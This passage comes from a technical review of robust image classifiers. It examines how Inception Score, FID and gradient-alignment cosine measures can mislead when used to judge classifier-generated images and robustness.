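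$$x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x_0\|_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal L(x',y),\qquad x_0\sim\mathcal N(\mu_y,\Sigma_y).$$

Gradient ascent ran for 60 steps per image, with a step size of 0.5 and $\epsilon = 30$ on CIFAR-10, and a step size of 1 and $\epsilon = 40$ on ImageNet. The scores cover 50,000 images per dataset, with equal numbers for every class.

These limits are loose. Adversarial training of the same classifiers used perturbations of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an all-black and an all-white CIFAR-10 image are only about 55 apart, so a change of 30 can replace most of the seed's content. The limit never takes effect on CIFAR-10, because 60 steps of length 0.5 can move the image at most 30.

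The seeds aren't neutral either. Drawing from a Gaussian fitted to $n$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_n$ is equivalent to computing

$$x_0=\mu_y+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}z_i\,(x_i-\mu_y),\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1).$$

Each seed is therefore a random blend of real images of the class, so it has some of the class's typical colours and layout before gradient ascent begins.

### The Inception Score

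The Inception Score depends on a fixed ImageNet classifier, the Inception network, which labels every generated image. Let $q(k|x)$ be the probability of label $k$ for image $x$, and $q(k)$ the average of these probabilities over all the generated images. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb E_x\sum_k q(k|x)\log\frac{q(k|x)}{q(k)}\Big).$$

*A Note on the Inception Score* (2018) points out that the logarithm of the Inception Score is a difference between two entropies, $H(k)-H(k|x)$. $H(k)$ is large when the labels vary across the set, and $H(k|x)$ is small when the network labels each image confidently.

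Suppose there are ten labels and a generator can only produce ten images, one perfect example of each class. Then $q(k|x)=1$ for the correct label and $q(k)=1/10$, so the sum is $\log 10$ for every image and the Inception Score is 10, the maximum. The generator would get the same score if it repeated each image 5,000 times, because the metric doesn't measure variety within a class. It also doesn't compare the images with real ones, so a strange-looking dog doesn't lower the score as long as the network confidently labels it a dog.

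In practice the maximum is 1,000, because the Inception network has 1,000 labels. Researchers use the same network for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. The real CIFAR-10 training images can therefore score above 10, which would be the maximum for a network with ten labels. Santurkar and colleagues report a score of 11.2 for them.

With gradient ascent, the variety term is easy to satisfy because the experimenter chooses equally many targets from every class. The score therefore mostly measures how confidently the Inception network assigns the images to the classes targeted with the classifier. It is very sensitive to this confidence. In the example with ten labels, if the probability of the correct label falls from 1 to 0.9 and the other nine labels share the rest equally, the Inception Score drops from 10 to 5.8, although the network still labels every image correctly.

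Gradient ascent can also optimize the Inception Score directly. *A Note on the Inception Score* describes following the Inception network's gradient until the network is almost certain of a chosen label, which is the same procedure as an adversarial attack. Images that started from random values scored 986, while those that started from an existing generator's outputs scored 900 and looked realistic. Real ImageNet training images score only about 332, so above that level a higher score can't mean that the images are more like photographs.

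### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID compares generated images with real ones. The Inception network converts each image into 2,048 features, taken from the layer just before its logits. The features of the real images have mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$, and those of the generated images have mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, give the usual formula, which treats both sets of features as Gaussian:

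$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

With a single feature, the FID reduces to $(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$. If the real data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a generator with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 has an FID of $0.5^2+0^2=0.25$. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 also has an FID of $0^2+0.5^2=0.25$. The first generator has the wrong mean and the second has only half the variety, so the FID alone doesn't show which fault a classifier's images have.

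FID also needs a lot of images. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found that FID clearly separated synthetic from real ImageNet pictures only with more than 2,000 samples. Most researchers use 50,000. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues add that the exact copy of the feature network and even low-level image processing affect the value, so FIDs from different papers may not be comparable.

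### Robust classifiers against the generators of 2019

Santurkar and colleagues compared their images with those from BigGAN, the state of the art at the time, and WGAN-GP, an older design. Both are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

| | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | FID, ImageNet |
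|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | – |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 | – |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier has a better Inception Score than BigGAN but a worse FID, almost five times as large. On CIFAR-10, the classifier has a lower Inception Score than both GANs.

Santurkar and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the images were made. Their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool networks other than the one that produced them. The Inception network therefore tends to label them very confidently, which raises their Inception Score. GANs instead learn to match real data, which is closer to what FID measures. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the reversal comes from one pair of models on one dataset. BigGAN's images were also larger, at 256 by 256 pixels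 compared with 224 by 224 for the classifier. BigGAN's Inception Score falls to 166.5 at 128 by 128, so resolution can change the score by more than the 26 points between the two models.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because by 2022 diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, had surpassed GANs in image quality and variety.

### Three gradients that can produce an image

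Researchers who generate images from classifiers follow different gradients. Let $S(x)=\log\sum_k\exp f_k(x)$ be the summed class evidence, which is large when any logit is large. The earlier formula for the gradient of the log probability then becomes $\nabla\log p_y=\nabla f_y-\nabla S$, where $\nabla S$ is the average of the logit gradients weighted by the class probabilities.

Following $\nabla\log p_y$ makes an image look more like class $y$ than like the other classes. The gradient $\nabla S$ doesn't depend on a target class and leads towards images that the network associates with classes in general. The logit gradient $\nabla f_y$ is the sum of the two.

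The gradients of the log probability, the logit and the summed evidence can point in very different directions. Adding the shared function to the earlier two-pixel classifier makes the cat logit $3x_1+50x_2$ and the dog logit $x_1+50x_2$. When both classes are equally probable, the log probability of "cat" has gradient $(1,0)$, the cat logit has gradient $(3,50)$, and the summed evidence has gradient $(2,50)$. Someone sampling with the summed evidence would therefore change almost only the second pixel, which doesn't affect any prediction.

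In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) use this decomposition to explain why robust classifiers can generate images. They treat the classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns lower energy to more probable images. The energy of image $x$ is $-f_y(x)$ with label $y$ and $-S(x)$ without a label. An ordinary classifier's labelled energy changes sharply around a real photograph and is lowest elsewhere, so moving to lower energy leads away from realistic images. Adversarial training repeatedly finds nearby images with high energy and lowers it, which flattens the energy around the photograph.

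Zhu and colleagues found that training changed the labelled energy consistently, while the unlabelled energy fluctuated without a trend. They suspected that $\nabla S$ adds noise unrelated to the class. When they dropped this term and followed the logit gradient alone, an adversarially trained network produced better images of ships, judging by ten images per method. Kaur and colleagues saw a similar improvement, but cross-entropy training doesn't guarantee it, because it doesn't constrain the part of the logits that all classes share.

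Zhu and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on images with random noise added, using three noise levels. The classifier trained with the strongest noise could generate recognizable cars, birds and ships. At the middle level the shape of a ship was visible, and at the lowest it was hard to recognize anything. The three classifiers had almost the same accuracy on clean images, so accuracy can't explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues judged these images by eye.

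### Classifiers that also learn to generate

A joint energy-based model (JEM) is a classifier that also learns the distribution of images. Its training adds a term for $\log p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is proportional to $\exp S(x)$. This term raises the summed evidence $S(x)$ on real images and lowers it on images the network generates. Adding the same function of $x$ to every logit would change this term, so joint training constrains the part of the logits that ordinary training leaves free.

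To generate images, these models typically use Langevin dynamics, which adds fresh noise at every step:

$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla\log p(x_{t-1})+\sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Here $\nabla\log p$ is the density score, which in JEM equals $\nabla S$. To generate images of a particular class, the researcher uses $\nabla f_y$ instead. An FID computed from samples that follow $\nabla S$ therefore evaluates a different gradient from the FID of Santurkar and colleagues, who followed the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.

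On CIFAR-10, Zhu and colleagues reported an Inception Score of 7.50 and an FID of 60.90 for an adversarially trained classifier, compared with 8.66 and 38.40 for JEM. Their method, JEAT, combines joint training with adversarial examples found by following the logit gradient, and reached 8.80 and 38.24. The three models rank in the same order on both metrics. A network trained only to classify robustly can generate images, but they are clearly worse than those from a network that has also learned to model images.

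*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these models with newer ones. Its method, EB-JDAT, trains the network to give clean, attacked and generated images similar energies. It can be added to existing joint models, here JEM++ and SADAJEM. WEAT is a form of adversarial training based on the energy view. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

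| CIFAR-10 | Inception Score | FID | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 8.76 | 38.40 | 4.3% |
| JEM++ | 8.29 | 37.12 | 41.1% |
| Earlier joint model with the lowest FID | 8.07 | 17.38 | 29.6% |
| JEAT | 8.80 | 38.24 | 28.4% |
| WEAT, seeds from principal components | 8.97 | 30.74 | 49.0% |
| WEAT, "informative" seeds | 3.50 | 177.92 | 49.0% |
| EB-JDAT with JEM++ | 7.66 | 39.67 | 64.6% |
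| EB-JDAT with SADAJEM | 8.05 | 27.42 | 66.3% |

JEM has almost no robustness under AutoAttack, yet its FID is practically the same as JEAT's, so a classifier can generate comparatively good images without being robust. The most robust model in the table has the second-best FID, but the version of EB-JDAT built on JEM++ is nearly as robust and has one of the worst FIDs.

The two metrics hardly agree on which models are best. Ranking the seven models from best to worst by Inception Score and by FID gives a rank correlation of about 0.04 if WEAT counts once, with its better seeds. Adding the failed WEAT run raises the correlation to 0.36, because a complete failure scores badly on both metrics. These correlations are rough with so few models, but they give little reason to treat the metrics as interchangeable. The table may also include images made with different gradients, since Zhu and colleagues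 generated JEAT's images with the logit gradient, while Jiang and colleagues' sampling formula uses the summed evidence.

### How much depends on the seeds and the stopping point

The two WEAT rows show most clearly how much this kind of measurement can depend on the seeds. Both rows describe the same trained network, so the gradient at any given image is the same. One set of seeds comes from a principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which training images vary. The other is the "informative" initialization that some newer joint models use. Changing the seeds raised the FID from 30.74 to 177.92, while the largest gap between any two other models in the table is about 22 points.

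Jiang and colleagues conclude from the second figure that WEAT generates poorly under equal conditions, with the same seeds used for every model. They also warn that generation may fail if the seeds differ from those used in training, so this comparison may not be fair. It would be better to test every classifier with several kinds of seeds and report all the results, since the classifier with the best gradient should do well with more than one kind.

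The same uncertainty affects a comparison within their own method. With only the adversarial classification loss, the network reached 63.0% accuracy under attack but an FID of 173.53, and its training collapsed partway through. Adding the term that ties clean and attacked images together barely changed accuracy under attack, at 64.7%, but cut the FID by three quarters, to 42.57. The added term may have greatly improved the gradient, or it may mainly have made training stable and the gradient compatible with those seeds.

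The number of steps affects the Fréchet distance even when the gradient is perfect. Suppose real data have one feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier supplies the exact density score, which is $-x$. The seeds have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, so their Fréchet distance from the real data is 1. If each step moves $x$ by $-0.1x$, the standard deviation shrinks by a tenth per step. After 7 steps it is 0.96 and the distance is 0.002. After 60 steps almost every sample is close to zero, and the distance is back up to 0.99.

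The gradient was correct throughout, but ascent without noise leads to the single most probable point instead of producing a realistic spread. Langevin dynamics with the same step ($\eta=0.2$) would settle at a standard deviation of 1.03 and a distance below 0.001. But Langevin dynamics gives exact samples only in the limit of tiny steps and unlimited time, so after a few dozen steps the seeds still have a large influence. An FID for gradient ascent therefore depends on the seeds, step size, stopping point and amount of noise as well as the gradient.

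### Using one classifier to grade another

Both metrics use the output of one image classifier to judge images made with another. If the two networks share a weakness, neither metric will reveal it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that, for generated portraits of people, FID was on average most sensitive to regions outside the face. ImageNet has no "face" or "person" class, so the Inception network responds to whatever else might match one of its labels, such as a seat belt or a bow tie.

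They then lowered FID without improving any image. They generated a large pool of images and kept a subset in which each label was the Inception network's top prediction as often as among real images. On five datasets this reduced FID by 8% to 11%. When they measured FID with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it fell by only 0.3% to 2.1%. If the selected images had been better, FID measured with CLIP should have fallen more. They could lower FID much further by weighting the images in the pool to minimize it directly.

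Gradient ascent does a similar kind of matching by design. With an ImageNet classifier and the same number of targets per class, the images have roughly the label frequencies of the real dataset, provided the Inception network recognizes the targets. This alone could explain part of a good FID, but it can't explain large differences between classifiers, because the label matching that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested improved FID by only about 10%.

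A more serious problem may be that the classifier and the network used to compute FID rely on the same features. ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, so an image with convincing fur and an impossible body could receive a good FID. FID also doesn't always agree with human judgments. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues describe a generator, FastGAN, that was trained using a network pretrained on ImageNet. Its FID was comparable to StyleGAN2's, but people rated its images as worse. Earlier research found that FID agreed reasonably well with human judgments of realism, and it probably still separates very bad images from good ones. It is less reliable for ranking classifiers with similar FIDs, especially when they differ in how much they have learned from ImageNet.

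### Steering a diffusion model with a classifier

Instead of making a classifier produce the whole image, researchers can use its gradient to adjust a generator that already works. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, did this with a diffusion model. At each stage $t$ of removing noise, the image $x_t$ moves in a direction that combines two gradients:

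$$\nabla\log q(x_t|y)+s\,\nabla\log p_y(x_t,t).$$

One term is the diffusion model's estimate of how to make a noisy image of class $y$ more realistic. The other comes from a classifier, and the scale $s$ sets its influence. A larger $s$ makes the class more obvious but the images less varied.

Most of the intermediate images contain a lot of noise, so an ordinary robust classifier wouldn't work here. Kawar and colleagues trained a classifier that takes the noise stage as an additional input. They added noise to each training image and then attacked it with perturbations of up to 0.5, stopping as soon as the classifier misclassified it. Without early stopping, heavy noise and a full attack together could overwhelm the network at the start of training. They compared their classifier with an existing one of the same design, which was trained on noisy images but without attacks.

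| ImageNet, 128 by 128 pixels | No classifier | Standard classifier | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 5.91 | 2.97 | 2.85 |
| Precision (higher is better) | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Recall (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of feature space occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones. The robust classifier produced more realistic images with less variety, a trade-off that a single FID value doesn't show. Kawar and colleagues used stronger guidance for the robust classifier ($s=1$) than for the standard one ($s=0.5$), because each did best at that setting. This difference may explain some of the shift from recall to precision.

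The standard classifier achieved about 96% of the improvement in FID (2.94 out of 3.06 points). The remaining 0.12 points are weak evidence that robust gradients are better, because the comparison used one classifier of each kind, with no reported variation between training runs. The gap may be small partly because the "standard" classifier trained on noisy images, which Kaur and colleagues showed already makes gradients more meaningful. The diffusion model also supplies most of the realism, so it can hide faults in the classifier's gradient that plain gradient ascent would expose.

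People saw a clearer difference between the robust and standard classifiers' images. Kawar and colleagues generated 200 pairs, each with one image from each classifier and the same class and random noise for both. They asked an average of 25 people per pair which image was more realistic and better matched the description. Among people who expressed a preference, the majority favored the robust classifier's image in 123 pairs and the standard classifier's in 63, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Across all individual answers the preference was modest, with 40.4% for the robust classifier's image, 32.4% for the standard classifier's, and the rest reporting no difference.

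Kawar and colleagues also argue that robust gradients can't act as attacks on the Inception network, because people can make sense of them. This fits poorly with Santurkar and colleagues' explanation for their own high Inception Score, which is that images from a robust classifier transfer as adversarial examples. A change to an image can add real features of a class and also exaggerate a network's confidence, so the survey is better evidence here than the FID.

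In the same paper, Kawar and colleagues also claim that adversarial training rules out Srinivas and Fleuret's manipulation, because any change to the gradients would alter the attacks and hence the loss. This is wrong, because the manipulation adds the same function to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged even on attacked images. The manipulation wouldn't affect guidance anyway, since guidance uses the gradient of the log probability, which stays the same.

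Bojan and colleagues used a robust classifier to correct an image generator. The classifier is trained to distinguish the generator's intermediate images from those obtained by running the generator backwards from real photographs, rather than to recognize objects. Its gradient moves the generator's images towards the ones derived from photographs. They report lower FIDs on CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet. This shows that gradients from an adversarially trained classifier can help correct images, but it doesn't test whether a gradient for "dog" adds features of a dog.

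### Scoring the seeds and a standard classifier

Results from gradient ascent would be much easier to interpret if researchers added two controls, computing the same metrics on the unaltered seeds and running a standard classifier of the same design through the same procedure.

Scoring the seeds measures how realistic the images were before the ascent. If Gaussian blends of ship photographs have an FID of 120 and the final images have one of 60, the ascent improved the score by 60 points. If the blends already have an FID of 65, it improved the score by only 5. Santurkar and colleagues published examples of their seeds but no metrics for them. Those metrics would also help explain WEAT's result by showing whether the second kind of seed was worse from the start or the network failed to improve it.

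The standard classifier shows how much of the result requires robustness. Zhu and colleagues included one in their results table but left its Inception Score and FID blank, and Santurkar and colleagues reported these metrics only for robust classifiers. As in the guidance experiment, the standard classifier needs its own search for a good step size and stopping point, because settings chosen for a robust classifier could disadvantage it. Kawar and colleagues had equivalents of both controls, an unguided generator and a standard classifier. Without the standard classifier, the fall in FID from 5.91 to 2.85 would have looked like strong evidence for robust gradients.

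## Cosine similarity with a chosen reference direction

Researchers can measure alignment without generating any images by comparing the gradient at a single image with a reference direction, a vector chosen in advance as the direction a well-aligned gradient should have. The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(v,r)=\frac{\langle v,r\rangle}{\|v\|\,\|r\|},$$

where $\langle v,r\rangle$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The cosine is 1 if the gradient $v$ and the reference $r$ point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Its square is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the reference. With a cosine of 0.1, 99% of the squared length lies in other directions.

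### What random directions give

Two random vectors with thousands of entries almost never point in similar directions, although two random arrows on paper easily can. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains this by choosing coordinates so that one of the vectors points along the first axis. The cosine is then the first coordinate of a random vector of length 1 with $D$ entries. The squares of the entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages $1/D$. The cosine has mean 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt D$.

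A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the cosine between a random direction and the reference has a standard deviation of 0.018. *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) reports that the angle's deviation from 90 degrees approaches a normal distribution as the number of dimensions $D$ grows. For CIFAR-10, about 95% of random directions are within two degrees of perpendicular to the reference. For a 224 × 224 colour image, the standard deviation is only 0.0026, so the same cosine is much less likely to arise by chance on a large image than on a small one.

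Some measures take the absolute value of the cosine, so their chance level isn't zero. For a random direction, the absolute value averages about $\sqrt{2/(\pi D)}$, or 0.014 for CIFAR-10.

These figures assume that every direction is equally likely. Natural images mostly vary smoothly from pixel to pixel, so blurred noise would typically have a larger cosine with an image than unblurred noise. If both vectors were random but confined to the same 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosine would be 0.1. A better baseline would pair each gradient with the reference for a different image, which keeps the smoothness of both vectors and removes only the connection between them.

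### The image itself as the reference

Etmann and colleagues took the photograph as the reference, because its structures reappear in the gradient maps of robust networks. With $i^*$ as the predicted class, their alignment is

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|\langle x,\nabla f_{i^*}(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f_{i^*}(x)\|}=\|x\|\,\big|\cos\big(x,\nabla f_{i^*}(x)\big)\big|.$$

The measure $\alpha$ is a length, so an image with larger pixel values has a larger $\alpha$ at the same angle. Dividing $\alpha$ by $\|x\|$ gives the absolute value of the cosine.

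The definition comes from the simplest possible classifier, which chooses between two classes by the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle$ for a fixed weight vector $z$. The gradient of this function is $z$ everywhere. Let $\rho(x)$ be the robustness at $x$, meaning the length of the smallest change $e$ that flips the prediction. To flip the sign, $\langle e,z\rangle$ has to cancel $\langle x,z\rangle$. A change of a given length has the most effect when it is parallel to $z$, in which case $|\langle e,z\rangle|=\|e\|\,\|z\|$. So the smallest sufficient length is

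$$\rho(x)=\frac{|\langle x,z\rangle|}{\|z\|}=\alpha(x).$$

For example, if $z=(3,4)$ and $x=(2,1)$, their dot product is 10 and $z$ has length 5. A change of length $10/5=2$ therefore reaches the boundary, and the alignment is also 2.

The equality fails once the classifier has a constant term. If the classifier uses the sign of $\langle x,z\rangle+b$, the distance to the boundary is $|\langle x,z\rangle+b|/\|z\|$, but $\alpha$ ignores $b$, so it depends on how researchers prepare the images. For example, if the gradient is $(1,-1)$ and there is no constant term, the image $(1,1)$ has a cosine of 0 and lies exactly on the boundary. Suppose researchers then subtract the constant image $(0.5,1.5)$ from every input, as many do with the average training image, and set $b=-1$ to compensate. The image becomes $(0.5,-0.5)$, and its cosine with the gradient rises to 1, the highest possible value.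 The classifier's predictions and gradient haven't changed, and the image is still on the boundary.

Etmann and colleagues acknowledged that alignment depends on shifts, normalization and colour space. They also pointed out that pixels in a black background have value 0, so they contribute nothing to $\langle x,\nabla f_{i^*}\rangle$, whatever the gradient is there. In a handwritten 3, the empty space on the left helps to distinguish it from an 8. A gradient that highlights this space contains useful information, but the entries there only increase the gradient's norm and so lower $\alpha$.

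### From linear classifiers to networks

Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Etmann and colleagues showed that each logit can be written as

$$f_i(x)=\langle x,\nabla f_i(x)\rangle+\beta_i(x),$$

where $\beta_i(x)$ collects the effect of the network's built-in constants (its biases). Let $j^*$ be the class whose boundary is nearest according to this local approximation. Write $g$ for the gradient of $f_{i^*}$, $g^\dagger$ for the gradient of $f_{i^*}-f_{j^*}$, and $\beta^\dagger$ for $\beta_{i^*}-\beta_{j^*}$. The approximate distance to the boundary, $\tilde\rho(x)$, is the logit difference divided by $\|g^\dagger\|$, and it satisfies

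$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|\langle x,g^\dagger\rangle|}{\|g^\dagger\|}+\frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}\le\alpha(x)+\|x\|\,\Big\|\frac{g^\dagger}{\|g^\dagger\|}-\frac{g}{\|g\|}\Big\|+\frac{|\beta^\dagger|}{\|g^\dagger\|}.$$

The first inequality uses alignment with the logit difference. The second replaces it with the single-logit alignment and introduces a term that grows as the two gradients diverge. In a network without biases, $\beta^\dagger$ is zero and the first inequality becomes an equality.

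The bound only limits robustness from above, so a fragile network can still have high alignment. High robustness requires high alignment only when the other terms are small, which happens when the biases matter little and the two gradients nearly agree.

To test the relation, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a 50-layer network on ImageNet at seven penalty strengths, then attacked 1,000 images per network. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, but on MNIST it levelled off once the distance to the boundary reached about 2.4. Around the same point, the size of the linear part relative to the logit difference fell from nearly 1 to below 0.5, so the biases had become more important. Under the theory, the relation should weaken when this happens.

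Within a single MNIST network, images with higher alignment were further from the decision boundary. On ImageNet, alignment and distance were not visibly correlated across images in any network. Errors in the approximate distance are unlikely to explain the lack of correlation, because the approximation closely tracked the distance that an attack found on both datasets.

On ImageNet, the median of $\langle x,g\rangle/\|g\|$ without the absolute value was about zero, so the gradient pointed away from the image about as often as towards it. The median alignment, which uses the absolute value, rose because the products spread further from zero in both directions.

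More robust ImageNet networks also behaved more like linear classifiers. The alignment term's share of the first bound grew from below 0.55 to almost 0.85 as the penalty increased. Higher alignment could therefore come from greater robustness, greater linearity or both, and an experiment with only one training method can't separate these explanations.

### The shortest step to another class

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, chose a difference between two images as the reference. Subtracting the same constant image from both leaves their difference unchanged, which solves the problem with the two-pixel example. For an image $x$ of class $y$, let $c$ be the other class whose decision boundary is nearest. The reference $\Delta x$ leads from $x$ to the closest point where images of class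 $c$ can occur. Their measure is the average cosine

$$\bar\alpha_{\Delta x}=\mathbb E_x\Big[\cos\big(\Delta x,\nabla(f_c-f_y)(x)\big)\Big].$$

It keeps the sign, so a gradient that points the wrong way lowers the average. Any function added to every logit cancels out.

Their theorem links this cosine to robustness for a pair of images, $x_i$ from class $i$ and $x_j$ from class $j$. It assumes that the classifier is the same linear function around both images, as far as the boundary between them, and that no third class gets in the way. Let $w$ be the gradient of $f_j-f_i$ and $b$ the constant term. If a misclassified image counts as having a negative distance, the two distances to the boundary are

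$$\rho(x_i)=-\frac{\langle w,x_i\rangle+b}{\|w\|},\qquad \rho(x_j)=\frac{\langle w,x_j\rangle+b}{\|w\|}.$$

Adding them gives

$$\rho(x_i)+\rho(x_j)=\frac{\langle w,x_j-x_i\rangle}{\|w\|}=\|x_j-x_i\|\cos(x_j-x_i,w).$$

The constant $b$ cancels because moving the boundary towards one image moves it away from the other by the same distance. If every image can be paired with an equally probable image of a neighbouring class, the average robustness is between $\bar\alpha/2$ times the shortest distance within a pair and $\bar\alpha/2$ times the longest, where $\bar\alpha$ is the average cosine over the pairs.

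Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two spheres in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1.0 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The best classifier puts its boundary halfway between them, at radius 1.15. Its gradient points straight outwards or inwards, along the shortest step to the other sphere, so the alignment is 1. The step has length 0.3, so the predicted robustness is $0.3\times1/2=0.15$, which matches the distance from either sphere to the boundary.

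Trained networks also fit the formula. A standard network classified 99.4% of the points correctly, with an alignment of 0.659 and a robustness of 0.099. Adversarial training raised the alignment to 0.851 and the robustness to 0.126. In both cases the robustness is close to 0.15 times the alignment. However, the shortest step here is a multiple of $x$, so the alignment is the same whether the reference is the step or the image, and this example can't show which reference is better.

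Assuming linearity is much less safe for real images. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared the distance the linear formula predicts with the distance an attack needed, and the two were very similar for only a minority of their datasets and training methods.

### Estimating the step with a generator

The closest image of another class is unknown, so Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues estimated it with GANs. For datasets with two classes, they trained a generator to output the change that would move an image into the other class, with a penalty to keep the change small. They trained a second network to classify real images correctly and to still assign altered images to their original class. For datasets with more classes, they used an existing generator that produces images of a requested class. They searched for an input that made it produce an image of class $c$ close to $x$, then subtracted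 $x$ from that image.

These estimates could be checked on synthetic data, where the true step is known. The estimated and true steps had a cosine similarity of 0.874 on the spheres and 0.893 on pictures of large and small squares. The method for several classes reached only 0.661 on a smaller version of the squares. This method has to recreate the whole picture, so its estimated step also includes any background detail that the generator gets wrong.

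These errors limit how high the measured alignment can be. If the estimated step has a cosine of 0.66 with the true step, a gradient that points exactly along the true step has a measured alignment of 0.66. The limit for CIFAR-10 is unknown. Most of the generated CIFAR-10 images resembled the intended class, but the generator failed more often on some classes, such as airplanes, and on images with white backgrounds.

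### The two references compared

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared standard networks, adversarially trained networks, and networks trained with an extra loss term that directly raises the alignment with $\Delta x$. The table shows averages over five networks of each kind. Robustness is the change per pixel at which half the test images are misclassified, with pixel values from −1 to 1. The last column is Etmann and colleagues' measure divided by the length of the image.

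| | Robustness | Cosine with shortest step | Absolute cosine with image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for alignment | 0.012 | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.031 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.171 | 0.075 | 0.038 |
| MNIST, trained for alignment | 0.325 | 0.592 | 0.320 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 0.554 | 0.181 | 0.043 |
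| Chest X-rays, standard | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays, trained for alignment | 0.020 | 0.163 | 0.064 |
| Chest X-rays, adversarially trained | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.023 |

On CIFAR-10, both measures rank the networks in order of robustness. On MNIST and the X-rays, the adversarially trained networks are the most robust, but the networks trained for alignment are by far the most aligned. An attack that doesn't use gradients gave the same order of robustness on all three datasets. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training also improves robustness in other ways, such as by making the network more linear. They used a different generator for the final measurement than for training, but training for alignment still raised the measure far above its level in a more robust network.

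They also take the higher cosines with the shortest step as evidence that robust gradients are closer to that step than to the image. The two columns have different chance levels, which weakens this evidence. On CIFAR-10, random directions would average 0 in the signed column, used for the step, and 0.014 in the absolute column, used for the image. The standard network's cosine of 0.008 with the image is below chance, probably because ordinary gradients are fine-grained and photographs are mostly smooth. A higher cosine also doesn't make a reference better, since using the gradient as its own reference would give a cosine of 1.

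All the CIFAR-10 values are small. An average of 0.041 over thousands of test images is clearly different from zero, but it corresponds to an angle of almost 88 degrees. A gradient at that angle has only about 0.2% of its squared length along the estimated step.

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues also varied the strength of adversarial training and calculated how strongly each measure correlated with robustness. The correlations for the shortest step and the image were 0.996 and 0.994 on CIFAR-10, 0.897 and 0.185 on MNIST, and 0.280 and 0.656 on the X-rays. The shortest step did much better on MNIST but worse on the X-rays. One possible reason for the X-ray result is that the labels come from a cut-off on a lung function test, and most patients were close to it. Two nearly identical X-rays can then have different labels, so the shortest step between the classes is tiny and its direction may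 mean little.

The choice of gradient also affected the results for the image reference. For the adversarially trained MNIST networks, the cosine was 0.043 with the gradient of the predicted class's logit and 0.030 with the gradient of a logit difference. On CIFAR-10, the two values were closer, at 0.031 and 0.029.

### Four directions used as training targets

Ganz and colleagues used reference directions to train classifiers, in order to find out whether aligned gradients make a network robust. For every training image $x$ with label $y$ and every class $k$, they chose a direction $g(x,k)$ and added a cosine term to the usual loss:

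$$-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{C}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla f_k(x),g(x,k)\big)\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the alignment counts. Training uses no attacked images. Other researchers had already found that shortening the gradient increases robustness, but the cosine term doesn't directly shorten it.

Three of the four directions lead from the current image to a representative $r_k$ of the target class, so $g(x,k)=r_k-x$:

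- **One image** uses the same arbitrary training image of class $k$ every time.
- **Class mean** uses the average of all the training images of class $k$, which can be rescaled to the length of a typical image.
- **Nearest neighbour** uses the closest image to $x$ from a limited set of class $k$. This is a cheap relative of the shortest step.

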